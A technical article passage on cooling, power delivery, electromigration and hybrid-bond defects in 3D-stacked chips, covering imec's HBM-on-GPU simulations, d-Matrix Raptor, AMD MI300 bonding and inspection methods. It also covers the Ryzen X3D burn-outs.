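| Silicon oxide | 1.2–1.4 | Measured by Guo and colleagues |
| Thin wiring levels, metal and oxide together | 1–3 | Measured by Guo and colleagues |
| Hybrid-bonded layer | more than 9 | Measured by Guo and colleagues |
| Diamond grown below 400 °C | 73–86 | Measured by Liu and colleagues |
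| Diamond in the twelve-layer design | about 105 | Modelled by Rich and colleagues |
| Silicon in a bonded chip | 127 | Measured by Guo and colleagues |

The wiring in these samples used ordinary silicon oxide, which conducts heat about six times as well as the porous insulator. A micrometre of such wiring would have between an eighth and a third of the thermal resistance at which the formula matches the Stanford study. A designer could therefore cool a stack better by going back to ordinary oxide, but signals would be slower, and scaffolding would then improve cooling less.

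Thermal resistance at the boundaries between materials matters more for diamond than for other insulators. Rich and colleagues treat the resistance of a boundary that conducts a billion W/m²/K as negligible. That resistance equals that of only 0.2 nm of porous insulator but 105 nm of their diamond, nearly half the thickness of the diamond in each layer. In a review, *Thermal management materials for 3D-stacked integrated circuits*, Woon, Kasperovich and colleagues (2025) at TSMC, Stanford and the University of Tokyo describe such boundaries as a growing bottleneck. The alternatives to diamond that they list also have weaknesses. Boron nitride, for example, conducts 200 to 750 W/m/K along the film but less than 5 across it.

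### Finding a chip that cools badly

Cooling defects, such as a gap under the diamond or a break in a pillar, are a kind of latent defect because they may have no electrical effect at first. The chip would compute correctly and pass its via and delay tests, but one spot would run hot and age quickly.

Liu and colleagues peeled their films off, and Guo and colleagues ground their samples away. These destructive measurements can support a bound on the conductivity a process achieves, but they can't be used to screen chips for sale. Woon and colleagues call for methods that measure heat flow on the production line without damaging the wafer.

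A maker could instead run each finished chip at full power and read temperature sensors in every layer. The chip would need its heatsink first, because twelve layers giving off 636 W/cm² would overheat almost at once without it. By then the maker would have paid for all twelve layers and the package. The same sensors could later show an operator that cooling has worsened, but they would miss a hot spot between sensors.

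### Carrying current through the stack

Almost all the heat a chip gives off comes from the electric power supplied to it. At 0.7 V, a chip that gives off 636 W/cm² draws about 900 amperes per square centimetre. If the current enters from one side, the nearest connections carry current for every layer above them. The voltage lost on the way to the farthest layer then grows as N(N + 1)/2, just as the temperature does, unless designers add more metal. The package normally supplies power from the side opposite the heatsink, so the coolest layer may receive the lowest voltage.

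Even two layers can make the voltage loss much worse. *Design of a Reliable Power Delivery Network for Monolithic 3D ICs*, a 2020 review by Hung and Chakrabarty, compares flat and monolithic versions of a signal-processing circuit. The steady voltage drop, caused by the resistance of the wires, rose from 27.6 to 68.1 mV. The drop during sudden changes in current was much larger but rose only from 323 to 347 mV. Higher resistance in the monolithic chip's power wiring increases the steady drop but also damps the voltage swings.

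The pillars of a thermal scaffold can carry current as well as heat. In simulations of the newer placement method, Rich and colleagues found that using them for both cut the worst steady voltage drop by a factor of 2.7 without using more area. This figure doesn't include losses in the voltage converter or in the interposer under the chip.

Heat and voltage drop also affect each other, because hot metal has a higher electrical resistance. Hung and Chakrabarty describe a simulation that calculates the temperature, then the voltage drop, and repeats until neither changes by more than 5%. In the simulation, the number of power vias between layers strongly affected both.

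### Electromigration

Electromigration is the slow drift of metal atoms in a wire, caused by current. The drift can leave a void at one end of the wire and make metal bulge out at the other end and touch another wire. Power wires are affected most because their current always flows in the same direction. Hung and Chakrabarty expect more electromigration in monolithic chips than in flat ones because the current density is higher.

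Engineers usually estimate the average time to failure with Black's equation:

MTTF = A × j⁻ⁿ × exp(Ea/kT)

Here j is the current density, A and n come from tests, and the other symbols mean the same as in the Arrhenius formula. With n = 2, doubling the current density cuts the lifetime to a quarter. At an activation energy of 0.9 eV, a typical value for copper, raising the temperature from 105 to 125 °C also cuts it to a quarter. Both changes together would cut it to a sixteenth.

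Short wires can escape electromigration altogether. As atoms pile up at one end, they create a pressure that pushes back, and in a short enough wire this stops the flow. The condition, called the Blech limit, is that the current density times the length must stay below a value set by the metal and its surroundings:

j × L ≤ Ωσ/(eZρ)

Ω is the volume of an atom, σ is the stress at which a void or bulge forms, eZ is the effective charge of a moving atom, and ρ is the metal's resistivity. Vias between layers are only about 100 nm long, which helps, but the relevant length is the distance over which atoms can move freely. A tall pillar therefore benefits only if barrier films divide it into short pieces. The horizontal power wires that feed the pillars are much longer.

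Factories can bound electromigration by running sample wires hot and at high current until they break. Hung and Chakrabarty caution that the exponent n in Black's equation varies with the test structure and that the equation doesn't hold under all conditions. The test wires should therefore resemble the real ones, with the same pillars, barriers and diamond. Calculating the bound also requires the temperature of each layer, so an error in the thermal model causes an error in the predicted lifetime.

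Failures in the power wiring can be hard to notice. The Duke self-tests send patterns through signal vias, but power vias can't carry them. When one power via breaks, its current shifts to neighbouring vias, which then wear faster. The first symptom may be a slightly lower voltage, which slows nearby circuits until one of them stores a wrong value. Voltage sensors in each layer could give earlier warning.

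### Stress migration

Metal atoms can also move without any current, a process called stress migration. As a chip cools after manufacture, copper shrinks more than the insulator around it, which leaves the copper stretched. Atoms slowly shift, which relieves the tension, and the gaps they leave can gather into a void, often beside a via. This can continue while a chip is in storage.

Hung and Chakrabarty say stress migration is a greater danger in monolithic chips than in flat ones, but don't analyse it. Diamond might make it worse, since diamond expands and shrinks far less than copper. Rich and colleagues kept their pillars small partly because larger ones might strain nearby transistors, a question they left for further study.

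Stress migration is hard to test because more heat doesn't always speed it up. Atoms move faster in hotter metal, but the metal is also under less tension because it is closer to the temperature at which it was made. The damage is usually fastest at an intermediate temperature, so engineers bake unpowered samples at several temperatures for weeks and watch for rising resistance. Samples for the twelve-layer design would need all twelve layers, because the copper in the bottom layer goes through eleven more rounds of heating and cooling before the chip is finished.

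## Memory stacked on a GPU and the temperature limits set by cooling

Bonded stacks also trap heat. Accelerators in late 2026 avoid much of this problem by keeping HBM beside the processor, but the length of the processor's edges then limits how many memory wires fit. Putting the memory on top would free the edges and shorten the wires, but the processor's heat would then have to pass through the memory to reach the cooler.

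imec (2025) simulated this arrangement with a 414 W GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI accelerator). Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes the model. Four HBM stacks, each with twelve hybrid-bonded memory chips, sit on the GPU on microbumps, with a cooler above them. The GPU peaked at 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory was beside it and the cooling was the same. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the Arrhenius formula predicts that the hotter GPU would age about 64 times as fast.

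### From 141.7 °C to 70.8 °C

imec first changed the stack itself. An HBM stack normally has a base die, a logic chip at the bottom that passes data between the memory and the processor. Removing it takes a layer and a source of heat out of the stack, although the GPU then has to do the base die's work. imec also merged the stacks, which reduces the poorly conducting gaps between them, and improved the use of thermal silicon. These are blocks of plain silicon that carry heat up from the GPU and produce none of their own.

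Next, imec halved the GPU's clock speed, because circuits that switch less often use less power. Finally, imec added cooling to the underside of the package.

| Design | Peak GPU temperature |
|---|---|
| Memory beside the GPU | 69.1 °C |
| Memory on top, no other changes | 141.7 °C |
| Base die removed, stacks merged, thermal silicon improved | about 120 °C |
| Clock also halved | below 100 °C |
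| Both sides also cooled | 70.8 °C |

The stacked version's final temperature is within 2 °C of that of the version with memory beside the GPU, but the side-by-side version needs only one cooler and runs at full clock speed.

Halving the GPU's clock speed made AI training steps only 28% longer. If only the clock-limited work slowed down, that work took up about 28% of the original step time. The GPU spent the rest of the time waiting for memory or for other GPUs.

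imec reports that the slower stacked design still does more work per unit of package area. The chip sizes in Ray, Karfakis and colleagues, in *Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems*, show how this is possible. In their simulation, modelled on NVIDIA's A100, the GPU covers 826 mm² and each HBM stack covers 87 mm². A GPU with four stacks beside it therefore needs at least 1,174 mm², and moving the stacks on top saves 30% of that. If each training step takes 28% longer, output falls by 22%, so output per square millimetre rises by about 11%.

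The operator would still need 28% more GPUs to do the same work in the same time. The gain is most useful where package space is scarce, and imec has in mind packages with four GPUs instead of today's one or two.

### Why memory has a lower limit than logic

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh each cell regularly by reading it and writing the value back. Heat speeds up the leak, so a hot cell needs refreshing more often, and the memory can't serve the processor while it refreshes.

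Designers use different temperature limits. *A3D-MoE* (2025), a proposed accelerator with HBM stacked on logic, keeps its DRAM below 95 °C, citing specifications from JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) allows logic to reach 105 °C, and the twelve-layer Stanford design allows it to reach 125 °C.

The temperature limit for DRAM is gradual at first. HBM doubles its refresh rate at one temperature and again at a higher one. Ray and colleagues cite reports that put these thresholds between 75 and 95 °C, depending on the manufacturer, and assume 85 and 95 °C in their model.

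| Memory temperature | Refresh rate | Refresh energy | Delay | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 85 °C | Normal | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 85 to 95 °C | Double | 2 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| 95 °C and above | Quadruple | 4 | 1.71 | 0.73 |

The timings that Long and colleagues use give similar losses. A refresh blocks a memory channel for 350 nanoseconds every 3.9 microseconds, or 9% of the time. Doubling the refresh rate raises this to 18%, which reduces the time the channel is available by about a tenth, from 91% to 82%.

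If NVIDIA's Rubin lost bandwidth at the rate in the bottom row, it could read its full memory about 56 times a second instead of 76, and the limit on token speed would fall in proportion.

Refreshing also produces heat. Ray and colleagues assume it accounts for 12% of a cool stack's energy, so quadrupling it would raise the stack's total by 36%. The effect on the whole package is small, because each stack in their model uses 5 W while the GPU uses 370 W.

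### What the 70.8 °C figure depends on

The 70.8 °C upper limit applies only to a GPU running imec's simulated workload at half speed, with coolant on both faces. The coolant's temperature matters as much as its flow. Each extra degree in the coolant adds roughly a degree everywhere in the package, so coolant 15 °C warmer would bring the GPU to about 86 °C. The memory chips touching the GPU would be nearly as hot and might need refreshing twice as often.

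The results also depend on the GPU's power. The simulated GPU uses 414 W, close to the 400 W of NVIDIA's A100, which launched in 2020. Newer accelerators use far more. If imec's GPU measures about 26 by 33 mm, the largest a single chip can be, it gives off an average of 48 W/cm² at full speed.

Long and colleagues searched for workable designs at higher power. At 120 W/cm², the best design with HBM on top of the logic delivered 3.1 terabytes per second before the logic reached 105 °C, compared with 14.9 for HBM beside the logic. They found no workable design with HBM on top at 90 W/cm² when they required twice as much memory.

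*Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by imec researchers, also shows how much the result depends on the layout. The researchers replaced the optimized stack's thermal silicon with DRAM, so that memory covered the whole GPU, and the peak temperature was 121.7 °C. They don't give the clock speed or total power, so it isn't clear how much of the 51 °C difference comes from losing the silicon.

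Chen and colleagues propose standing the memory chips on edge instead, with strips of silicon, copper or diamond between them to carry heat upward. With silicon strips and the same memory capacity, the peak temperature fell to 103.4 °C. Taller chips hold more data but make the GPU hotter, and even a 5 mm stack with diamond strips reached 86.9 °C. Building each memory layer from several smaller chips, which are easier to make, raised the peak to 91.5 °C.

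### When cooling or a sensor fails

If the cooler under imec's package failed, the GPU would settle just under 100 °C at half speed. If the clock limit also failed, perhaps because a firmware update raised it, the GPU would settle near 120 °C. Losing only the cooler would still matter if nobody noticed, because at an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a month just under 100 °C ages a chip about as much as six months at 70.8 °C.

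If the coolant stopped flowing, the temperature would keep climbing. In the model by Ray and colleagues, the package covers 15 cm² and has a heat spreader 3 mm thick. If the spreader is copper, warming it by 1 °C takes about 15 joules, so a 400 W package would heat it by about 26 °C per second, taking it from 70.8 °C to 95 °C in about a second. The cold plate and the coolant left inside it would slow this down, but the chip's protection would still have to act within seconds.

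The first protection is throttling, in which the chip lowers its clock speed, and usually its voltage, when a sensor reads too high. Ray and colleagues assume that power falls with the square of the clock speed, so half the speed would mean a quarter of the power. Halving the clock had a smaller effect in imec's simulation, where it lowered the temperature from 120 °C to 100 °C. If the coolant was between 25 and 45 °C, that is only about a fifth to a quarter of the chip's temperature rise above the coolant. The reason may be that imec lowered the clock without lowering the voltage, and that memory and leakage use power at any clock speed. Engineers who rely on throttling should therefore measure how much it cools their particular chip.

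Ray and colleagues found that, with the same cooler, throttling reduced performance by 1 to 2% when the memory was beside the GPU and by 10 to 18% when the two were stacked. A stronger cooler recovered up to 12.5%. These figures are for steady operation, and the model doesn't cover a sudden loss of cooling.

If throttling can't hold the temperature down, a separate circuit should cut the power at a fixed limit. HBM has a dedicated output pin to signal a dangerous temperature. A shutdown protects the hardware but stops the job, which the operator must restart from its last saved state. A throttled chip still produces correct results, but they may arrive too late for a system with a deadline.

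A faulty temperature sensor could lead to wrong answers. If a sensor reads 10 °C too low, memory at 97 °C would be refreshed at the rate meant for 87 °C, half as often as it needs. The weakest cells could then lose their bits between refreshes. Error-correcting codes repair many of these errors, so a rise in corrected errors may be the first warning.

Changing the layout can also move heat away from the sensors. In one of the on-edge designs, Chen and colleagues rotated the memory 90 degrees, which cooled 55% of the GPU's area but raised the GPU's peak temperature by 2 °C. Sensors in the cooler area would have recorded only the drop in temperature.

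A full-power test before sale can detect a badly fitted cooler, but it cannot detect a pump that will fail two years later. Operators therefore also need flow meters and coolant thermometers that work independently of the chip.

### How far to trust the thermal models

All of imec's temperatures come from simulation. Barua and colleagues list common simplifications in thermal models, such as ignoring the thermal resistance between materials, assuming thin films conduct heat as well as bulk material, and leaving out the feedback between leakage current and temperature. These simplifications tend to make the predicted temperature too low, so a chip could exceed its temperature limit even when the model predicts that it won't.

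The October 2026 measurements by Guo and colleagues show that real structures can conduct heat much less well than is usually assumed. The copper in their through-silicon vias had a thermal conductivity of 72 W/m/K, compared with 127 in earlier measurements of plated copper. Their aluminium wiring had a conductivity of 173, compared with 237 for bulk aluminium. Ray and colleagues assume about 400 for the copper connections between chips, and they give this as one reason why a better filler around the connections made no measurable difference. The filler might matter more if the copper conducted as poorly as in Guo and colleagues' vias, but those vias are only 2.2 µm wide, and wider connections may conduct better.

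Guo and colleagues used their measured values to simulate a stack with a hot spot. The measurements improve the model's inputs, but they didn't compare the predicted temperature with that of a working stack under heat.

Most reported errors for thermal simulators come from comparing one simulation with another. Long and colleagues checked a fast model against finite-element simulations, which divide a package into small pieces and calculate the heat flow between them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ICE 4.0*, compared a model that treats each layer as a uniform blend of its materials with one that keeps the detailed layout. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Composable AI-Accelerated Iterative Solver for 3D-IC Thermal Modeling*, trained neural networks to imitate Celsius, a commercial simulator from Cadence.

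| Model | Compared with | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model, Long and colleagues | Finite-element simulation | Up to 8.3 °C in logic and 1.7 °C in memory |
| Refined model, Long and colleagues | Finite-element simulation | Up to 2.3 °C |
| Uniform layers, Zhu and colleagues | Detailed layout | Hot spot 4.1 °C too cool |
| Neural networks, Li and colleagues | Celsius | 0.25 °C on average; the largest error in each case averaged 1.1 °C |

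These comparisons show that a fast model can reproduce a slow one's results, which is useful when designers have thousands of layouts to check. Li and colleagues' solver takes 0.82 seconds to simulate a package that takes the Celsius simulator 146 seconds. But if both simulators use the same wrong conductivity, both will give the same wrong temperature. Li and colleagues also left out contact resistance between the parts, and their logic chips gave off at most 5 W/cm², about a tenth of the estimate for imec's GPU.

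The errors matter most when a design is close to its limit. If imec's model underestimated temperatures by 8 °C, the final design would reach about 79 °C and the memory could still refresh at the normal rate. The same error in the design with one cooler could put the GPU well above 100 °C.

A test stack with several heated layers, which is needed to check Stanford's model, would also test imec's. The tests should include a run with one cooler switched off, because the temperature bound must also hold in that case.

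### Putting the logic on top

Designers can also put the memory at the bottom and the logic next to the cooler. Heat from the logic then escapes without crossing the memory, but Long and colleagues point out that the logic's power and signals have to cross it. In simulations by Ray and colleagues, this arrangement performed up to 3.7% better than memory on top because the GPU could run at a higher clock speed.

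In this arrangement, the memory ends up at about the same temperature as the logic above it, or slightly hotter. DRAM gives off little heat, but with no cooler underneath, most of that heat must leave through the logic.

The US company d-Matrix has chosen this order for Raptor, an accelerator for running AI models. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a logic chip sits face to face on a DRAM chip, with connections 36 µm apart. According to d-Matrix, liquid cooling can keep a single layer of DRAM under 100 °C if the stack gives off no more than 50 W/cm². HotHardware describes versions with up to four layers of DRAM, but that limit wouldn't cover those with more than one.

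d-Matrix designed the memory to work at 105 °C. It says that cells which hold their charge for 32 milliseconds at 85 °C hold it for only 4 milliseconds at 105 °C, so they need refreshing eight times as often. With the HBM timings that Long and colleagues use, refreshing that often would block the memory for 72% of the time. d-Matrix puts the loss in Raptor at under 1.4%, because each refresh has 16 to 32 times fewer rows to read.

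Hot memory also has more transient errors, so Raptor has stronger error correction. Of its 840 memory banks, 72 are spares. If 1% of the banks were faulty when manufactured, about eight would need replacing. That would leave about 64 spares, some of which d-Matrix could use for banks that fail later.

Knight (2026), in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*, reports that d-Matrix expects to release Raptor in 2027 and has built a test chip, Pavehawk, to prove that DRAM can work underneath logic. In *Going Vertical* (2026), d-Matrix says it tested Pavehawk across a range of voltages and temperatures and met its targets for performance and power. It doesn't say what the temperatures were or how hot the DRAM became under a working load.

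Those measurements would be especially valuable because Raptor's predicted maximum of 100 °C is only 5 °C below the temperature the memory is designed for. Some of the logic predictions from the fast model by Long and colleagues were wrong by more than 5 °C.

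## AMD's MI300 accelerators and defects in copper bonds

AMD's MI300 accelerators, on sale since 2023, also put computing chips next to the cooler, but stack them on other logic chips instead of on DRAM. Hybrid bonds join the two levels, with more than a million copper joints per square centimetre.

AMD's own account, *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (Dhavaleswarapu, 2024), describes computing chips hybrid-bonded on top of base chips, which hold the cache and the network that connects everything. The base chips sit on a silicon interposer beside eight stacks of HBM. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* independently identifies the bond as SoIC, TSMC's version of hybrid bonding, and counts eight computing chips on four base chips in a 76.8 by 72 mm package. *3.5D Advanced Packaging Enabling Heterogenous Integration of HPC and AI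 Accelerators*, by AMD's Mandalapu and colleagues, gives the package's power as 750 W.

Before the MI300, Graphcore had used TSMC's hybrid bonding process to add a layer of capacitors to an AI processor. The capacitors steadied the power supply and let the chip run 40% faster, according to Patel (2022), in *Packaging Developments From ECTC 2022*. AMD's next generation, the MI350, kept the stacked design but used two base chips instead of four, according to TweakTown's *AMD details Instinct MI350*. The MI455X of 2026 also has hybrid-bonded computing chips.

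### How a bond forms and how it goes wrong

Each step in making the bond can leave its own kind of defect.

| Step | Possible defect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Copper pads too far below the surface | A gap remains, so the joint is open or weak |
| Polishing | Copper pads too high | The copper pushes the faces apart, and the insulator cracks or peels |
| Surface activation | Rough or dirty insulator | Less of the surface bonds |
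| Alignment | Pads offset from each other | Higher resistance, and less insulation between neighbouring pads |
| Contact | A trapped particle | A void that covers many pads |
| Heating | Too little copper growth, or too much stress | Weak copper joints, or peeling |

After polishing, the factory treats the insulator with a plasma. Slides by Alam, Mandalapu and colleagues (2024), *2nd Generation 3D V-Cache Enablement*, show that hydroxyl (OH) groups on the surfaces hold the two faces together weakly at room temperature, and that heating replaces these weak links with strong silicon-oxygen-silicon bridges and releases water. *Cu-Based Thermocompression Bonding and Cu/Dielectric Hybrid Bonding for Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuits* suggests that some water at the joint helps by softening rough spots, so that more of the surface can bond.

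Heating also closes the gap between the copper pads. *Low-Temperature Cu/SiO2 Hybrid Bonding with Low Contact Resistance Using (111)-Oriented Cu Surfaces* gives the expansion as 16.6 parts per million per degree for copper and 4.4 for the oxide around it. At those rates, a pad 1 µm deep heated by 300 °C grows about 3.7 nm more than the oxide. Two such pads could close a gap of about 7 nm, or somewhat more because the oxide squeezes the copper upward.

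The depth of the recess must therefore be correct to within a few nanometres on every pad that matters. Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, a model of bonding yield, calculate the chance that a chip survives this step as

Y = p^N

where p is the chance that one pair of pads joins properly and N is the number of pairs that have no spare. For a million such pairs to give a 99% yield, no more than one pair in 100 million can fail. In their example the recess of each pad has a standard deviation of 1 nm, so the gap between two facing pads has one of 1.4 nm. To reach one failure in 100 million, the average gap must be about 8 nm smaller than the largest gap that heating can close.

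Too little recess is also dangerous, because expanding copper then pries the insulator apart. In the model, the stress that the insulator can withstand is

σ = A√(2Ew/t)

Here A is the share of the surface in true contact, E is the stiffness of the oxide, w is the energy needed to separate a unit area of the bond, and t is the thickness of the oxide. With the values Chen and Gupta use, a perfectly smooth bond could withstand about 340 megapascals, and a bond with only half its surface touching could withstand half as much. Patel reports that for its densest image sensors, Sony instead polishes the oxide lower than the copper, which takes a special process.

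Misalignment becomes harder to avoid as pads shrink. Chen and Gupta recommend keeping the total offset within half the diameter of the larger pad. When a factory bonds whole wafers, bowing stretches one wafer relative to the other, and the misalignment grows with distance from the centre. With Chen and Gupta's fitted values, a bow of 100 µm would shift pads at the edge of a 300 mm wafer by 1.35 µm. Correction can reduce the bow to about 10 µm and the shift to 0.14 µm. AMD instead bonds individual chips onto a wafer, so each chip has its own placement error.

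Particles do damage out of all proportion to their size, because the chips are stiff and can't bend sharply around them. The model gives the radius of a void as

r = (k₁L + k₂)√t

where L is the distance from the centre, t is the particle's thickness, and k₁ and k₂ come from experiments. A particle 1 µm thick near the centre leaves a void with a radius of 230 µm. At a pitch of 9 µm, the smallest that Alam and colleagues give for AMD's cache chips, that void covers about 2,000 pads. In whole-wafer bonding it also leaves a trail of smaller voids, up to 9 mm long near the edge, because the bond spreads outward from the centre and breaks up behind the particle. A spare pad next to the original would fail along with it, so spares for this kind of defect need to be some distance away.

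Chen and Gupta assume 0.1 particles per square centimetre. Patel puts AMD's cache chip at 6 by 6 mm. If every particle under a chip were fatal, particles alone would limit the yield to about 96.5% for the cache chip and about 90% for a 1 cm² chip. Real yields can be higher because many pads carry power and have numerous duplicates, and others are dummies that only help with polishing.

A void also blocks heat. In *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the thermal conductivity of the pad layers on the two sides of a sound bond in a six-chip stack. It was 1.1 to 1.8 W/m/K in one layer and 1.8 to 4.3 in the other, well below the 20 and 100 or so that a simple average of the copper and oxide would suggest. But the layers are so thin that a heat flow of 100 W/cm² would warm them by only about half a degree. At the same heat flow, an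 air gap half a micrometre high would add nearly 20 °C if the heat couldn't spread sideways. In an MI300X, heat from the computing chips escapes upward without crossing the bond, so a void would mainly trap heat from the base chip.

### What the published tests cover

Patel's conference report includes TSMC's results for 6 by 6 mm test chips with connections 3 µm apart. The chips had daisy chains, in which one current passes through many joints in turn. With less than 0.5 µm of misalignment, 98% of bonds worked and resistance barely changed. Between 0.5 and 1 µm, the chains still worked, but resistance rose sharply in the worst tenth of them. Above 1 µm, yield fell to 60% and every measured chain exceeded the resistance limit.

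Chips in the middle range are the reliability concern, because they would pass a test for open circuits although some of their joints may have little copper in contact. In Chen and Gupta's model, a joint likewise passes if more than half of the smaller pad is in contact. Halving the contact area doubles the current density, which would shorten the electromigration lifetime considerably. The effect of a flaw also depends on its position. According to *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages*, a void at the edge of a pad concentrates both current and stress, while a void in the insulator can let in moisture and start a crack.

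AMD has published stress-test results for its stacked cache, which uses the same general process as the MI300.

| Test | Duration | Result | Number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated heating and cooling | 2,500 cycles | Pass | Not given |
| Storage at high temperature | 1,000 hours | Pass | Not given |
| Heat and humidity, no voltage | 96 hours | Pass | Not given |

Alam and colleagues also saw no apparent damage to the bond afterwards. This is good evidence against a major weakness in the bond, such as an insulator that peels after a few hundred cycles, but without the number of units tested, it can't show that the failure rate is low. If none of 30 units failed, the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence, while if none of 3,000 failed, it could be no more than 0.1%.

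These are also tests of heat, moisture and mechanical strain, and the slides include no electromigration results. Patel says AMD's data on the first generation of stacked cache raised no concerns at normal voltages. Sony measured contact resistance in a chain of 200,000 joints at a pitch of 1 µm and found it several orders of magnitude lower than in a conventional process. The joints were new, so the result gives little information about how they age.

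### What each inspection method can find

An acoustic microscope sends ultrasound through water into the chip and maps the echoes. Air reflects almost all the sound, so even a very thin gap shows up if it is wide enough. Sound at 200 MHz has a wavelength of 7.5 µm in water, which limits the detail to roughly 10 µm. The method is well suited to finding voids caused by particles, which are hundreds of micrometres across, but a single failed pad would be at or below its limit.

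Infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 µm passes through silicon and can resolve details about 1 µm across. Metal blocks it, however, and a finished processor has many levels of metal wiring. Voids appear as interference fringes, which become hard to see when the void is thinner than about a quarter of the wavelength, or 0.3 µm.

X-rays pass through the whole package and show where the copper is, so they can reveal misaligned pads. They are poor at finding peeled insulator, because a thin gap absorbs almost the same amount as a sound bond. Resolution falls as the area in view grows. If a detector 4,000 pixels wide captured the full width of an MI300X, each pixel would cover 19 µm, about two pads. A close-up of a small area can be much sharper, but scanning the entire package of every unit that way would take far too long.

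| Method | Finds well | Tends to miss | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Voids and peeling | Single bad pads | 10 µm across |
| Infrared | Voids and alignment marks, where no metal is in the way | Anything behind metal | 1 µm across, 0.3 µm high |
| X-ray | Misplaced or missing copper | Thin gaps | 19 µm for a whole package, finer in close-up |
| Electrical | Open signal joints | Weak joints and duplicated power joints | Depends on the circuit |

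Electrical tests are the only practical way to check every signal joint, but they measure a joint's condition only indirectly, through its effect on a circuit. If one joint in a chain of 200,000 had ten times the normal resistance, the total would rise by less than 0.005%. Engineers can find such a joint on a test structure with dedicated measuring contacts, but a working accelerator has no room for these contacts at every pad. Failed power joints, like failed power vias, are even harder to detect.

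Picosecond ultrasound gives much finer depth information. Chen and colleagues at Peking University used a laser pulse to send a sound wave into the pads and timed its echoes. Sound travels through copper at 4,700 metres per second, so an echo from a depth of 550 nm returns after about 234 trillionths of a second. The echo from the bond had a different shape from an ordinary copper-to-oxide echo, which may reflect the quality of the bond. However, they first had to polish the stack to within a micrometre of the bond, and the laser spot covered several pads at once.

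The method therefore can't be used to screen chips that will be sold. For joints less than a micrometre apart, the review of HBM packages recommends combining non-destructive imaging with cross-sections of sample units.

### What a missed bad die costs

An MI300X has eight bonds between its computing chips and base chips. If each bond succeeded 99% of the time (an illustrative figure, not AMD's), all eight would succeed in 0.99⁸, or 92%, of packages. If AMD tested only after assembly, it would have to scrap about one package in thirteen, including its twelve logic chips, interposer and eight expensive stacks of memory.

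Testing partway through assembly avoids most of that waste. Each base chip carries two computing chips, and both bonds would succeed in 98% of these three-chip units. If AMD tested the units before placing them on the interposer, it would scrap 2% of the units and no memory.

The scheme also relies on good chips going in, but some defective chips pass their tests. A standard estimate of their share among the chips that pass is

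D = 1 − Y^(1−c)

where Y is the yield of the chips before testing and c is the share of possible faults that the test covers. With a 90% yield and 95% coverage, about 0.5% of the chips that pass are bad. That sounds small, but a package with twelve such chips would have a 6% chance of containing at least one. Raising the coverage to 99% would cut the chance to 1.3%.

More testing before assembly isn't always cheaper, however. In *Optimizing Scan Test Economics Trade-Offs in Homogeneous 3D SICs via Cost Modeling*, Iaria, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which extra tests on a bare chip cost more than they save. Early test patterns find most faults, so the last ones take time and catch little. The model drops some of these last patterns before stacking but always applies the full set to the finished package. The team used six months of STMicroelectronics production data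 for an automotive chip with 20 million gates, then simulated stacks of four and eight of these chips.

| Assembly | Ordinary patterns: share kept | Cost saving | Reordered patterns: share kept | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | 54% | 3.12% | 8% | 6.1% |
| Eight chips, tested after each bond | 56% | 3.44% | 16% | 6.08% |
| Eight chips, tested only at the end | 56% | 3.18% | 23% | 5.23% |

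The reordered patterns first test the places most likely to fail, such as tightly packed parts of the layout, so a much shorter test finds most of the bad chips. A stack needs more patterns than a single chip, and it needs the most when the maker leaves all later testing to the end. Costs climb steeply if the maker cuts too many patterns.

The exact percentages may not carry over to a product like the MI300. The production data came from flat chips, and STMicroelectronics' costs and yields are confidential. The formulas also include a price for each bond but not the chance that it fails. Adding bond failures would make tests between steps more valuable. But Chen and Gupta point out that any friction can create particles, so a probe that touches a chip before bonding might cause some of the defects the maker wants to avoid.

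Chips that pass testing also differ in durability. *Reliability-Constrained Die Stacking Order in 3DICs* (Chan, Kahng and Li, 2013) found in simulation that the arrangement of fast and slow chips could change the expected life of a three-chip stack by up to 44%. A slow chip needs a higher voltage to keep up, which makes it hotter, so it should go nearest the heatsink. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's printed formula multiplies the chips' failure rates, which should be added when a stack needs every chip. The advice on order still makes sense. According to Dhavaleswarapu, AMD does something related by using the chips' performance in earlier tests to choose which ones to package together.

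### The Ryzen X3D burn-outs

The best-known failures of hybrid-bonded chips involved AMD's Ryzen X3D desktop processors. The 7800X3D has a cache chip on top of an eight-core processor chip. In April 2023, owners of this and related models reported burnt contact pads and, in some cases, melted motherboard sockets.

In its second statement, which AnandTech published in full, AMD said it had found the root cause and issued firmware to stop motherboards from running the processors outside their limits. The changes included a 1.3 V cap on the SoC voltage, which supplies the memory controller and other circuits outside the cores. The motherboard maker ASUS explained, in a statement included in Wccftech's *AMD & Its Board Partners Issue First Official Statement on Ryzen 7000*, that boards had to raise this voltage to run memory at high speeds. Bonshor (2023), in *AMD Issues Second Statement on Ryzen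 7000 Burnout Issues*, noticed that AMD's fix covered several power supplies, so SoC voltage may not have been the whole problem.

Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet, destroyed some 7800X3D processors in its own tests. In *Investigating Reddit's Exploded 9800X3D CPU*, its reporters Burke, Clayton and Thang (2024) later attributed the failures to too much voltage for too long. The insulators inside the transistors broke down and caused short circuits, which grew hot enough to melt silicon. The motherboard's overcurrent protection should have cut the power, but its limit was far too high. The processor's own thermal protection may also have been inadequate.

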